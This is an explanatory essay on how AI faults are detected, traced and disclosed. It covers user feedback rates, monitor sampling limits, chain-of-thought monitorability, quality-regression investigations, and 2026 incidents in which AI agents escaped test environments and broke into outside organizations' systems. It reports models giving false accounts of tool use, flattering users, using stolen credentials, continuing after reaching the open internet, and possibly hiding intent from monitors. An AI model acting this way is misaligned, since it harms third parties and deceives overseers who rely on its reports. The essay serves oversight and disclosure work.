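| A false account of which tool the model used | 2% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 in 50,000 | 500 days |
| A bias that shows only across thousands of answers | 0% | – | – | – | 0 | No report |

Anyone can recognize an insult in a model's output, but an insecure line of code can go unnoticed even when it is on the screen. The program still runs, and few users know enough about security to spot the flaw.

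A false account of tool use is harder to catch because the answer may still be correct. GPT‑5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. In the table, one user in fifty is assumed to open a record of what the model did, and one in ten of those users is assumed to notice the discrepancy.

A biased model might tend to suggest slightly lower salaries to women than to men. Each suggestion is reasonable on its own, so no single conversation contains anything to report.

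### What users recognize and report

Even when a fault is easy to see, most users don't report it. BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public in August 2022, had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside its replies. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of replies and a thumbs-up to 2.6%. Paid reviewers rated a sample of the replies that had received neither and considered 17.5% of them bad.

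Out of 1,000 replies, users marked 22 as bad and passed over about 167 others that the reviewers would have called bad. At most 12% of the bad replies got a thumbs-down. Most of the complaints were about nonsensical or off-topic replies, which take little expertise to spot. Only 31% of users ever pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Some users don't give feedback because they don't know they can. In a survey of 526 users described in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 27 gave this reason, and 21 said they lacked the time or interest. A more prominent feedback button could help the first group.

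People respond to bad answers by correcting the model or rephrasing the question. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback of some kind, including praise, in 485 of the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. But the developer won't learn about a mistake from such remarks unless it searches conversations for them.

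Users rate some harmful behavior more favorably than usual. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution. Among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

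This was also true where users appeared to have adopted the false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where people had followed the assistant's advice and acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. This was because many of them regretted it in the same conversation. Users evidently give a harmful answer a low rating when they recognize the harm, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory thinks the assistant was right.

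Users who want a forbidden answer are unlikely to complain when they get it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that many of the prompts that led to praise in WildChat were jailbreak attempts, with users encouraging the model to continue. A developer who looked only at thumbs-down ratings would miss these conversations, and one who trained the model on the ratings could make the problem worse. Approval doesn't always keep a fault from being noticed, as enough users disliked the flattery in GPT‑4o's April 2025 update for OpenAI to see the problem within three days.

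### One complaint among many

Even when reports of a fault reach the developer, they may be too few to notice among all the others. Suppose a service receives 1,000 complaints a day about the quality of its answers, and a new fault adds 20. If complaints arrive independently, the daily total varies by about √1,000, or 32, by chance, so nobody could tell from a total of 1,020 that anything had changed.

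Over several days the extra complaints add up faster than the random variation does. With *c* ordinary complaints and *x* extra ones a day, the excess after *n* days is *xn*, while the typical random variation is √(cn). If an analyst waits until the excess is three times the random variation, then

xn = 3√(cn), so n = 9c/x²

With the numbers above, that takes 22.5 days. After 23 days the developer would have received about 23,460 complaints instead of 23,000, with a typical random variation of about 150. If the fault produced ten extra complaints a day instead of 20, the wait would be 90 days. Halving *q* therefore quadruples the wait for a visible rise in the total, although it only doubles the wait for the *first* report.

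Real complaints are less regular than this. A 2% rise in usage would add 20 complaints a day, and news coverage or an unpopular redesign could easily add more. Many complaints also reflect personal taste. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected criticisms from real conversations and used a language model to decide whether each would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would. The rest included complaints like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan.

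Sorting complaints by subject makes a new fault much easier to see. If four of the 1,000 daily complaints usually concern medicine doses and a new fault adds 20 more, the count in that category rises from 4 to 24. Chance would almost never produce such a jump, so the developer could notice it on the first day. Sorting helps only if the categories capture something the new complaints have in common.

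On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which led to worse answers. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the early reports were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began to investigate only in late August, after the reports had continued and become more frequent.

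On August 29, another change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even then the reports were confusing, because many users had problems while others saw normal performance. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was also likely to be sent there again. This makes it easier for that user to notice a decline, but it also means a given number of bad answers reaches fewer people who might report them.

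A single report can be enough to reveal a problem if the developer can verify it. When a parent writes that the assistant gave the wrong number of milliliters in a teaspoon, an engineer can ask the same question and see the error. A complaint that the assistant "has gotten worse lately" doesn't give the engineer anything specific to test. If a behavior produces one report every 100 days, the number of reports will never rise visibly, so the developer depends on someone taking that one report seriously.

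### Monitoring live traffic

Automated monitors can detect a problem without any user complaining. If a monitor scans a fraction *f* of all messages and detects the behavior in a fraction *d* of the occurrences it scans, it flags an occurrence with probability *f* × *d*. A flagged occurrence counts toward *q* only if somebody then looks at the flag.

Suppose a monitor scans all 1 billion messages in the opening example and flags half of the 100 daily occurrences. It also wrongly flags one in 100,000 ordinary messages, which makes 10,000 false alarms a day. An employee who checks 200 randomly chosen flags a day would find about one real case daily, reducing the mean wait from 100 days to about one.

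Published monitoring has often relied on samples. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes language models that check replies for 20 kinds of undesired behavior. The company uses them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then runs them on real traffic after release to check the forecasts. It analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from August 2025 to March 2026.

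*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how often graders found certain problems in GPT‑5.4's replies. Of every 100,000 replies, 110.2 contained disallowed sexual content, 35.2 gave a false account of a web search, and 3.7 contained disallowed content about self-harm. Users would rarely catch the false accounts of a search, but a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 250 of them.

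Sampling is much less likely to catch rare behaviors. The same 700,000 replies would have only a 7% chance of including a behavior that occurs once in 10 million replies. Williams and colleagues also used traffic from the second and third weeks after GPT‑5.4's release, which suited a test of forecasts, but a monitor meant to catch problems early would have to start on the first day.

A monitor can reveal a trend that individual users could not see. Sharma and colleagues ran classifiers over 1.5 million Claude conversations from Anthropic's data and found a severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. They also examined more than 500,000 rated interactions from the previous year. The share with a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion had risen, sharply around June 2025. They published these findings in January 2026 but could not say whether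 the models, the users, or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

### Conversations that monitors don't read

These samples exclude many conversations because of privacy rules or the product used. In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues analyzed ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, employee and Enterprise traffic, the API, Codex, and conversations with file attachments.

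If people who opt out use ChatGPT much like everyone else, leaving them out only makes the sample smaller. Excluding a whole product or feature is more serious because a fault that occurs only when the model reads an attached spreadsheet, for example, cannot appear in this sample, however large it is. People may also choose Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, which would then be underrepresented in the sample.

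Similar restrictions can slow the investigation of users' complaints. In the 2025 case, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the bad answers harder to examine. Anthropic also keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the longer trend in rated conversations. These protections are valuable to users, but they lower *q*.

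### Problems that monitors aren't looking for

A grader that checks for 20 known behaviors will not report one that isn't on its list. OpenAI had all the data it needed to find ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, but counted uses of the word only after a researcher asked. Each grader in OpenAI's monitoring also judges one reply at a time, so it would miss a bias that is visible only when somebody compares replies.

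OpenAI runs a separate automated audit that searches for new kinds of misalignment. It examined about 700,000 GPT‑5.4 replies and found none. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit finds every new behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behavior that averages ten cases would often appear fewer than ten times by chance, so they set the threshold at a rate that averages 20 cases, or about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. At that rate, the chance of fewer than ten cases is only 0.5%.

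On a service with a billion messages a day, a behavior just below this threshold could occur almost 29,000 times a day. The assumption that the audit catches every behavior with more than ten cases is also generous, because the only evidence for it is that the audit found one fairly common behavior in retrospect.

Language models used as monitors can also overlook mistakes that a user would point out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult questions. One error changed a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then had a model revise each answer twice, once with a user's criticism and once without.

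In 205 cases, the stronger of the two models tested fixed the error only when it had the criticism. An even stronger model then compared the revisions made with and without the criticism, and chose the correct one in 54.6% of these cases. In the rest, it chose the faulty one or rated the two equal. When the criticism came from real conversations, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time. The 34% figure is less reliable because human reviewers often disagreed with the automated decision about which answers had fixed the problem.

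The weakness in comparing two answers probably carries over to monitoring a single one, though the tasks differ. In a further test, a model judged answers correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it needed the user's criticism. A monitor built from a similar model may therefore miss some of the released model's mistakes. Users have information that neither model has, such as what they meant by the question or whether the code worked when they ran it.

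### Dependence on readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's graders read this reasoning when they look for misaligned behavior. It can show that a model knew a statement was false, which the answer alone may not. OpenAI warns that future models might reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intent. A better monitor would not recover the missing steps, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that successful monitoring depends on the monitored model as well as on the monitor.

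So far, losing access to a model's reasoning may not matter much for the behaviors OpenAI tracks. Williams and colleagues used public WildChat conversations to estimate how often models would misbehave in real use. For misaligned behavior, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.5 on average when graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance. Some behaviors can be detected in other ways, such as checking a record of the model's actions to see that it never ran a search. But if a model gives deliberately bad advice that looks like an honest mistake, a monitor may need to read its reasoning to tell the difference.

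## Tracing reports to a cause

A user who complains that an assistant "has gotten worse" may be right about the answers without knowing what changed. The model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, may be different. The software around the model can also change while the weights stay the same, and so can the user's own habits. Engineers have at least six kinds of cause to tell apart:

| Possible cause | Example | How to test for it |
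|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training rewarded an odd habit | Give the old and new models the same prompts and settings |
| System prompt | A new line asks for short answers | Remove the line and repeat the requests |
| Serving infrastructure, the servers and software that run the model | Some requests go to the wrong servers | Send the same request to each type of server |
| Product settings | The default amount of reasoning is lower | Change the setting back |
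| The user's own prompt | Conversations have become longer | Rerun a saved prompt from before the decline |
| Chance variation | One bad answer follows several good ones | Repeat the request many times on each version |

Only the developer can run most of these tests. A user can repeat a prompt or change a setting, but cannot choose which server handles the request.

Chance variation is easy to mistake for a real change. In April 2026, the benchmark maker BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination test, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026) reports a rebuttal by Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher. The first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, Calcraft found that the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily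 be chance.

A comparison also needs the right baseline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests in which Anthropic's newest model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But two older Claude models had scored 50% and 51%, so these figures are little help in explaining what went wrong that spring. Anthropic had made its programming assistant worse by then, but neither comparison was good evidence of it.

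### Anthropic's investigation in August and September 2025

Anthropic conducted two of the best-documented investigations and published dates for nearly every stage. Both concern cases where the assistant did its work badly, so they don't show how long it takes to trace a harmful disposition, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive.

In the first case, Anthropic found three separate bugs:

- **August 5:** A routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs.
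- **August 25:** A faulty configuration on some servers made several models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write obvious syntax errors in code.
- **August 25 or 26** (Anthropic gives both dates): New code for choosing the next token triggered a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.
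- **August 29:** A routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the routing error more common.
- **August 31:** In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.
- **September 2:** Anthropic withdrew the faulty configuration.
- **September 4:** It began rolling out a fix for the routing error and withdrew the new token code for one model, Claude Haiku 3.5.
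- **September 12:** It withdrew that code for Claude Opus 3 too, after noticing users' reports.
- **September 17:** It published a full account, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

Anthropic had already posted a notice on August 29. According to IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), a copy of that notice, an update to the serving software had made Opus 4.1 worse from August 25 to 28. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved early on August 30. The routing error had its worst hour the next day, and Sonnet 4 kept producing stray characters until September 2, so anyone who had trouble with Sonnet that weekend could have read that the problem was over while it was still going on.

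On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved bugs and an ongoing investigation into complaints about Opus 4.1. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models three days later.

### Why the investigation took so long

Anthropic did not start looking for a cause until most of the 30 days between the routing error and its fix had passed, because the early complaints looked like the usual ones. Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, so this caution is understandable.

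Anthropic's own evaluations didn't show the decline either. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model usually gets 80% right, and eight questions (0.8%) go to the wrong server. Missing all eight would lower the score by less than one percentage point, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. The actual effect was probably smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the live service, where they can catch routing errors.

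Users' reports contradicted one another because the bugs affected some people and not others, even when they used the same model on the same day. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the routing error had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud service, the error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than one in 250,000.

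Because of the compiler bug, the same prompt from the same user could work once and fail the next time. The bug's behavior also changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code from that model as a precaution.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some users suspected Anthropic of throttling Claude or secretly changing the model. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand. Outsiders had no good way to check, since a deliberate cut and a routing error can look the same in a single conversation.

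Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the work, because engineers often couldn't see the conversation they needed to reproduce a reported problem. Users can get around this by submitting the conversation themselves. OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex, its programming assistant, when it investigated similar complaints that October. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that engineers could then trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model, and that they sorted through more than 100 reports a day.

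### The Claude Code case in spring 2026

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar mix of causes the following spring. The causes were the three product changes described earlier: a lower default for reasoning, a bug that discarded the model's reasoning after an idle hour, and a system prompt line that limited the length of answers. The weights had not changed and the API worked normally, so a developer who checked the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

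Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, published the most detailed outside analysis on April 2. It covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and suggested that the model had been reasoning much less since February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so the saved sessions no longer contained it. He also acknowledged that the model had been deciding for itself how long to reason since February 9, and that Anthropic had lowered the default effort in early March.

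Cherny's explanation, written around April 6, was reasonable but incomplete. He didn't mention the bug that discarded reasoning, which had been live for about eleven days. Finding one real cause can make the remaining complaints look explained too. Anthropic's later account is also incomplete, because the earliest change it lists dates from March 4 and cannot have caused a decline in February. That decline may have come from the February 9 change, from the missing data, or from both.

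Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the discarded reasoning because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the public version.

Some customers routinely used the long-idle sessions that Anthropic called a corner case. Willison had eleven such sessions open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones. Staff who usually start fresh sessions and customers who work like him would give conflicting reports about the same software.

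The system prompt line limiting the length of answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic identified it by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality. Such a drop is hard to detect in a small test because reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 77%, for example, takes nearly 3,000 answers from each version.

### How two faults can hide each other

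Suppose a recipe assistant gets two changes in the same week. A new line in the system prompt asks for at most 100 words, and a new product setting cuts off every answer after 100 words. Users complain that recipes are missing their last steps. An engineer could check 100 recipes under each combination and find this:

| | Cutoff on | Cutoff off |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt line present** | 90 incomplete | 88 incomplete |
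| **Prompt line removed** | 90 incomplete | 2 incomplete |

If the engineer removes only the prompt line, 90 recipes are still incomplete because the software cuts them off. If she restores the line and turns off only the cutoff, 88 are still incomplete because the model leaves out steps to stay brief. Each test makes the change it removes look harmless, although either change alone can leave nearly all the recipes incomplete.

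She can avoid this by going back to the last good version and adding each change to it separately. Either change then ruins the recipes as soon as she adds it, but this method misses changes that do harm only together. Anthropic's length limit may have been partly an example, since the company says it hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes. Testing every pair would catch such cases, but 60 changes make 1,770 pairs.

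Faults can also hide each other over time. If engineers fix a fault that causes 60 complaints a day while complaints about another rise from 10 to 70, the total stays at 70. They may conclude that the fix failed and undo it.

A workaround for one bug can hide another. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a compiler bug.

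### Narrowing down the cause

A fault is easier to trace when all the bad answers have something obvious in common. In April 2026, answers from Anthropic's API got worse only for requests that used structured outputs, a feature that makes the model follow a fixed format. According to *Incident History*, a copy of Claude's status page, the problem lasted less than ten hours.

OpenAI had no such clue when it investigated Codex. The team moved all employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn parts of the software on or off. It then tested hardware, software versions and recent prompt changes separately. It found several small faults rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting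 more tools than before, and more sessions had become so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made its work less accurate.

This search seems to have missed at least one fault. Fitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a version released on October 1, 2025. Codex was starting other programs with different environment settings from those the user had chosen. Fitch says this happened only on certain setups and produced no obvious error message. OpenAI's tests covered the affected versions but may not have included such a setup. By his account, he reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release, with steps to reproduce the problem, which led to a fix the next day.

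Anthropic likewise says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to solve the spring 2026 case. A useful report includes the exact prompt, the software version, the settings and the time, so an engineer can repeat the request and look up what changed.

Version logs help trace a problem only if they include the change that caused it. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists more than 100 changes to Claude Code from April 15 to 18, but not the system prompt line that limited the length of answers. Anthropic shipped that line on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so users who noticed worse code could reasonably blame the model. Flags that a company can switch remotely cause similar confusion because they can change how the software behaves without changing its version number. Anthropic (2026) has since added a setting that stops Claude Code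 from fetching these flags.

Users can run a much stronger test when they can return to an old version. In *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, a user on a Google developer forum describes an update to a programming tool after which the model reached its output limit on large tasks. The problem disappeared when the user went back to the old version, returned when they updated again, and disappeared after a second downgrade. Because the model and prompts were the same each time, the update was almost certainly the cause, though the test couldn't show which part of it was responsible. Developers can also restore an old version on their servers, and can end a problem this way before they understand it, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o's flattery.

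Causes in a model's weights are harder to isolate, because engineers can't remove part of its training the way they can delete a line from a prompt. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins by comparing answers to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the "Nerdy" personality favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The mentions had also spread to answers without that personality, so turning it off couldn't remove them completely. OpenAI had to change the reward and filter the training data.

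## The delay between knowing and telling

A developer that knows about a problem may still not disclose it for weeks. Finding the cause takes some of that time, but the rest is a choice. Laws and customs can shorten this delay, but they can't shorten the wait for a rare trigger to reveal a problem.

This delay runs from T₂, when a report reaches someone at the developer who can act on it, to T₄, when the public learns of the problem. If the problem harmed an outside organization, the date that organization finds out also matters, because it can't repair its website or change its passwords until then.

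### Four incidents in 2026

Between April and July 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside organizations' systems during training or testing. The companies, the victims and journalists have since published enough dates to separate most of the stages.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer knew | Those affected heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 19 (June 18 in the US) | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 (September 23 in the US) |
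| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16, through its own detection; OpenAI made contact about the link on July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI; full reports August 26 |
| Anthropic's Claude, three organizations | From April, day unknown | Between July 21 and July 30 | Two by July 30, one later; days unknown | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May, day unknown | End of July | Unknown | September 18 |

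Where only the month is known, the gaps below cover every possible day in it, and "end of July" counts as July 31.

| Incident | Occurrence to developer's knowledge | Knowledge to notice | Knowledge to publication | Occurrence to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days | 97 days |
| Hugging Face | 7–9 days | Same day | 1 day, but Hugging Face had published 4 days before OpenAI knew | 3–5 days to the victim's account, 8–10 to OpenAI's |
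| Claude | 82–120 days | 0–9 days for two organizations, unknown for the third | 0–9 days | 91–120 days |
| Gemini | About 61–91 days | Unknown | About 49 days | 110–140 days |

The models in these incidents were running in training or in tests, some without their usual safeguards, and OpenAI says the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a prototype it never meant to release. The incidents therefore show how long the stages after discovery can take, but not how long it takes to discover a problem in a released model. They also include only incidents that someone eventually made public, so the longest delays may be missing.

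The developer made the first public announcement in only one of the four cases. Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets, announced the attack on it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Anthropic announced its own incidents, though it had started looking for them only because of OpenAI's statement.

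The victims' own monitoring made a large difference. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. By contrast, neither Anthropic nor the organizations its models had entered noticed anything at the time, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. Victims who haven't noticed an incident depend entirely on the developer to find it and tell them.

### When does a developer "know"?

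It is harder to tell when a developer learned of a problem than the tables suggest. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission around May 26, which was 46 days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Another alert followed on July 5. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

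OpenAI's delay in telling the public was one day if the problem is defined as the July attack, which nobody there could have known about in May. If the problem is defined as agents escaping their test environment, T₂ falls in May or June and the delay was three to eight weeks. A company will also look faster if it dates its knowledge from when its leaders understood what was happening rather than from the first alert.

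Before OpenAI knew it had a role in the attack, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to July 17, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to July 16. The one-day difference is minor here, but it would matter under a law that gives a company 72 hours to report an incident.

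### A notice that nobody read

OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a retrospective review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach internally by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10.

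The email went to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Agency staff first noticed it at 2:12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. They began to verify the flaw after the weekend, on September 14, and confirmed it on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the flaw nine days after the email, and the public learned of it five days after that.

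The 97 days from breach to announcement therefore divide roughly as follows: up to 54 before OpenAI logged the breach, at least 29 before it told anyone in Australia, 9 inside the Australian government, and 5 more before the public heard. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticized OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

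The noticing probability *q* applies to this email as much as to a user's complaint, because a report helps only if someone who can act on it reads it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company should have contacted officials directly. He said it had treated the breach as a technical matter, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish report citing the Guardian. Developers can be just as hard to reach, as Barton-Cooper found when he reported a jailbreak to xAI.

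### Fixing first and coordinated disclosure

Publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it shows attackers where to look. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder therefore reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and both sides agree on when to publish. Software researchers commonly allow 90 days for a fix. The researchers who got ChatGPT to repeat its training data in 2023 sent OpenAI their draft 90 days before publishing it, so that wait made up a quarter of the public's 363-day latency.

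The deadline protects the public from a company that would rather never fix the flaw. Without a deadline, a finder who has promised to keep quiet until the flaw is fixed has no way to hurry the company.

How much the silence protects people depends on how soon somebody else would find the same flaw. If that takes *M* days on average, the chance that someone does so within 90 days is

P = 1 − e^(−90/M)

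If others would need 1,000 days to find a weakness, the chance that someone else finds it within the window is about 9%, so waiting makes sense. For a jailbreak that others would find after five days, the expected number of independent discoveries in the same window is 18, so keeping it secret mostly hides it from the people who could defend against it.

The 90-day custom also fits language models imperfectly. Users of ordinary software have to install a fix, which can take weeks, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a jailbreak for everyone at once. That would allow a shorter window, but blocking one input may leave similar ones working, as AISI expected with GPT‑5.6 Sol. The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies other people hold, so those copies may never be fixed. A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, in which case the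 person who finds it has to notify all of them.

Some finders don't publish what they find. In July 2026, the finder of a universal jailbreak said he was withholding it. Such an announcement reveals that a weakness exists, but outsiders can't check the claim or judge how serious it is. Whether the developer has the details matters most, because it can then work on a repair while the public waits. Otherwise, the developer's latency keeps growing even though the public has been told about the jailbreak.

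The need for repairs usually doesn't justify a delay in telling the *victim*, since the victim often has to make them. On July 5, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised software made by JFrog, and it reported the flaw to JFrog the next day. The Medicare portal also had a flaw that only its owner could fix, but OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the owner.

Victims have their own reasons to delay publication. The Australian government spent part of September verifying the flaw and securing the portal. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

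### Legal and commercial interests

An early statement can also create legal risk for the company that makes it. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were behind it, so when OpenAI admitted this, it identified itself as the party responsible in a possible criminal case. Lawyers will want to check every sentence of such a statement, and a company may prefer to say little while it could still turn out to be liable.

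Google said it had not announced the Gemini incidents because the model had done no damage to the companies, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google also argued its safety checks had worked as intended, since the model stopped each time. Google says it made sure the three companies knew about the incidents.

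Google had reason to expect trouble if it disclosed its incidents, though no evidence has emerged that it stayed silent for commercial reasons. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs, US senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development. In the Fable 5 case in June, a private report to officials had led to a worldwide shutdown within a day. Google avoided most of that attention for seven weeks, but then had to explain both the incidents and its silence.

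Google's reason is also weaker than it looks. Whether a model did damage is a good test of what the victim needs to hear urgently, but other developers can also learn from a harmless incident. The model had guessed a password and used other people's credentials on real companies' systems. Another model might not have stopped, and in one of Anthropic's incidents the model continued after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet.

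### What early publication achieved

The events after July 21, when OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face, are the best argument for publishing early. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own tests, and nine days later disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. Irregular, the security firm that had run the Gemini tests, told Google about those incidents at the end of July, also after learning of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own retrospective review.

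OpenAI's short statement helped uncover at least three older incidents that had gone unnoticed for between one and four months. OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, 36 days after the statement. If it had said nothing until then, and Anthropic had reacted just as fast, Anthropic's disclosure would have come in early September instead of July.

Hugging Face's even earlier announcement on July 16 may have mattered less for tracing the attack. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI would presumably have contacted Hugging Face even without the announcement.

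The case for waiting is that early accounts contain mistakes. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach traces how Hugging Face's account changed. The company first reported access to limited internal data while it was still assessing the effects on its customers. A detailed reconstruction on July 27 added findings about customer content, and later edits corrected the stated length of the attack. On July 30, Hugging Face corrected what it had said about the involvement of third parties, a kind of error that can harm an organization that did nothing wrong.

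Anthropic's first count was also incomplete. A much larger search later brought the total to four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Independent review takes even longer. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Waiting for a complete and independently checked account would often delay disclosure by several months.

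But a company can publish what it knows before it has a complete account. Dubach considers Hugging Face's first notice correct for what the company knew at the time, because it left open what was still uncertain. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a first statement on July 21 and added to it on July 29. It presented a timeline at a security conference on August 5, and on August 26 it published its technical report alongside a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune (2026).

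This was too slow for some. By July 24, AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI gave no date for its report, according to a second Fortune article (2026). Still, the people who most needed to act could do so within days, and the corrections to Hugging Face's account did little visible harm compared with the value of what the early statements revealed.

OpenAI has since adopted this view about the Medicare breach as well. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and give them regular updates.

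When a model has already harmed someone, the victim should probably hear the same day if possible, and the public soon afterward, with any uncertain details marked. If a jailbreak still works, the model's developer should hear at once, but publishing the exact input can wait until the flaw is fixed. Other developers can start checking their own models once they know what kind of weakness to look for.

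### Reporting deadlines in law

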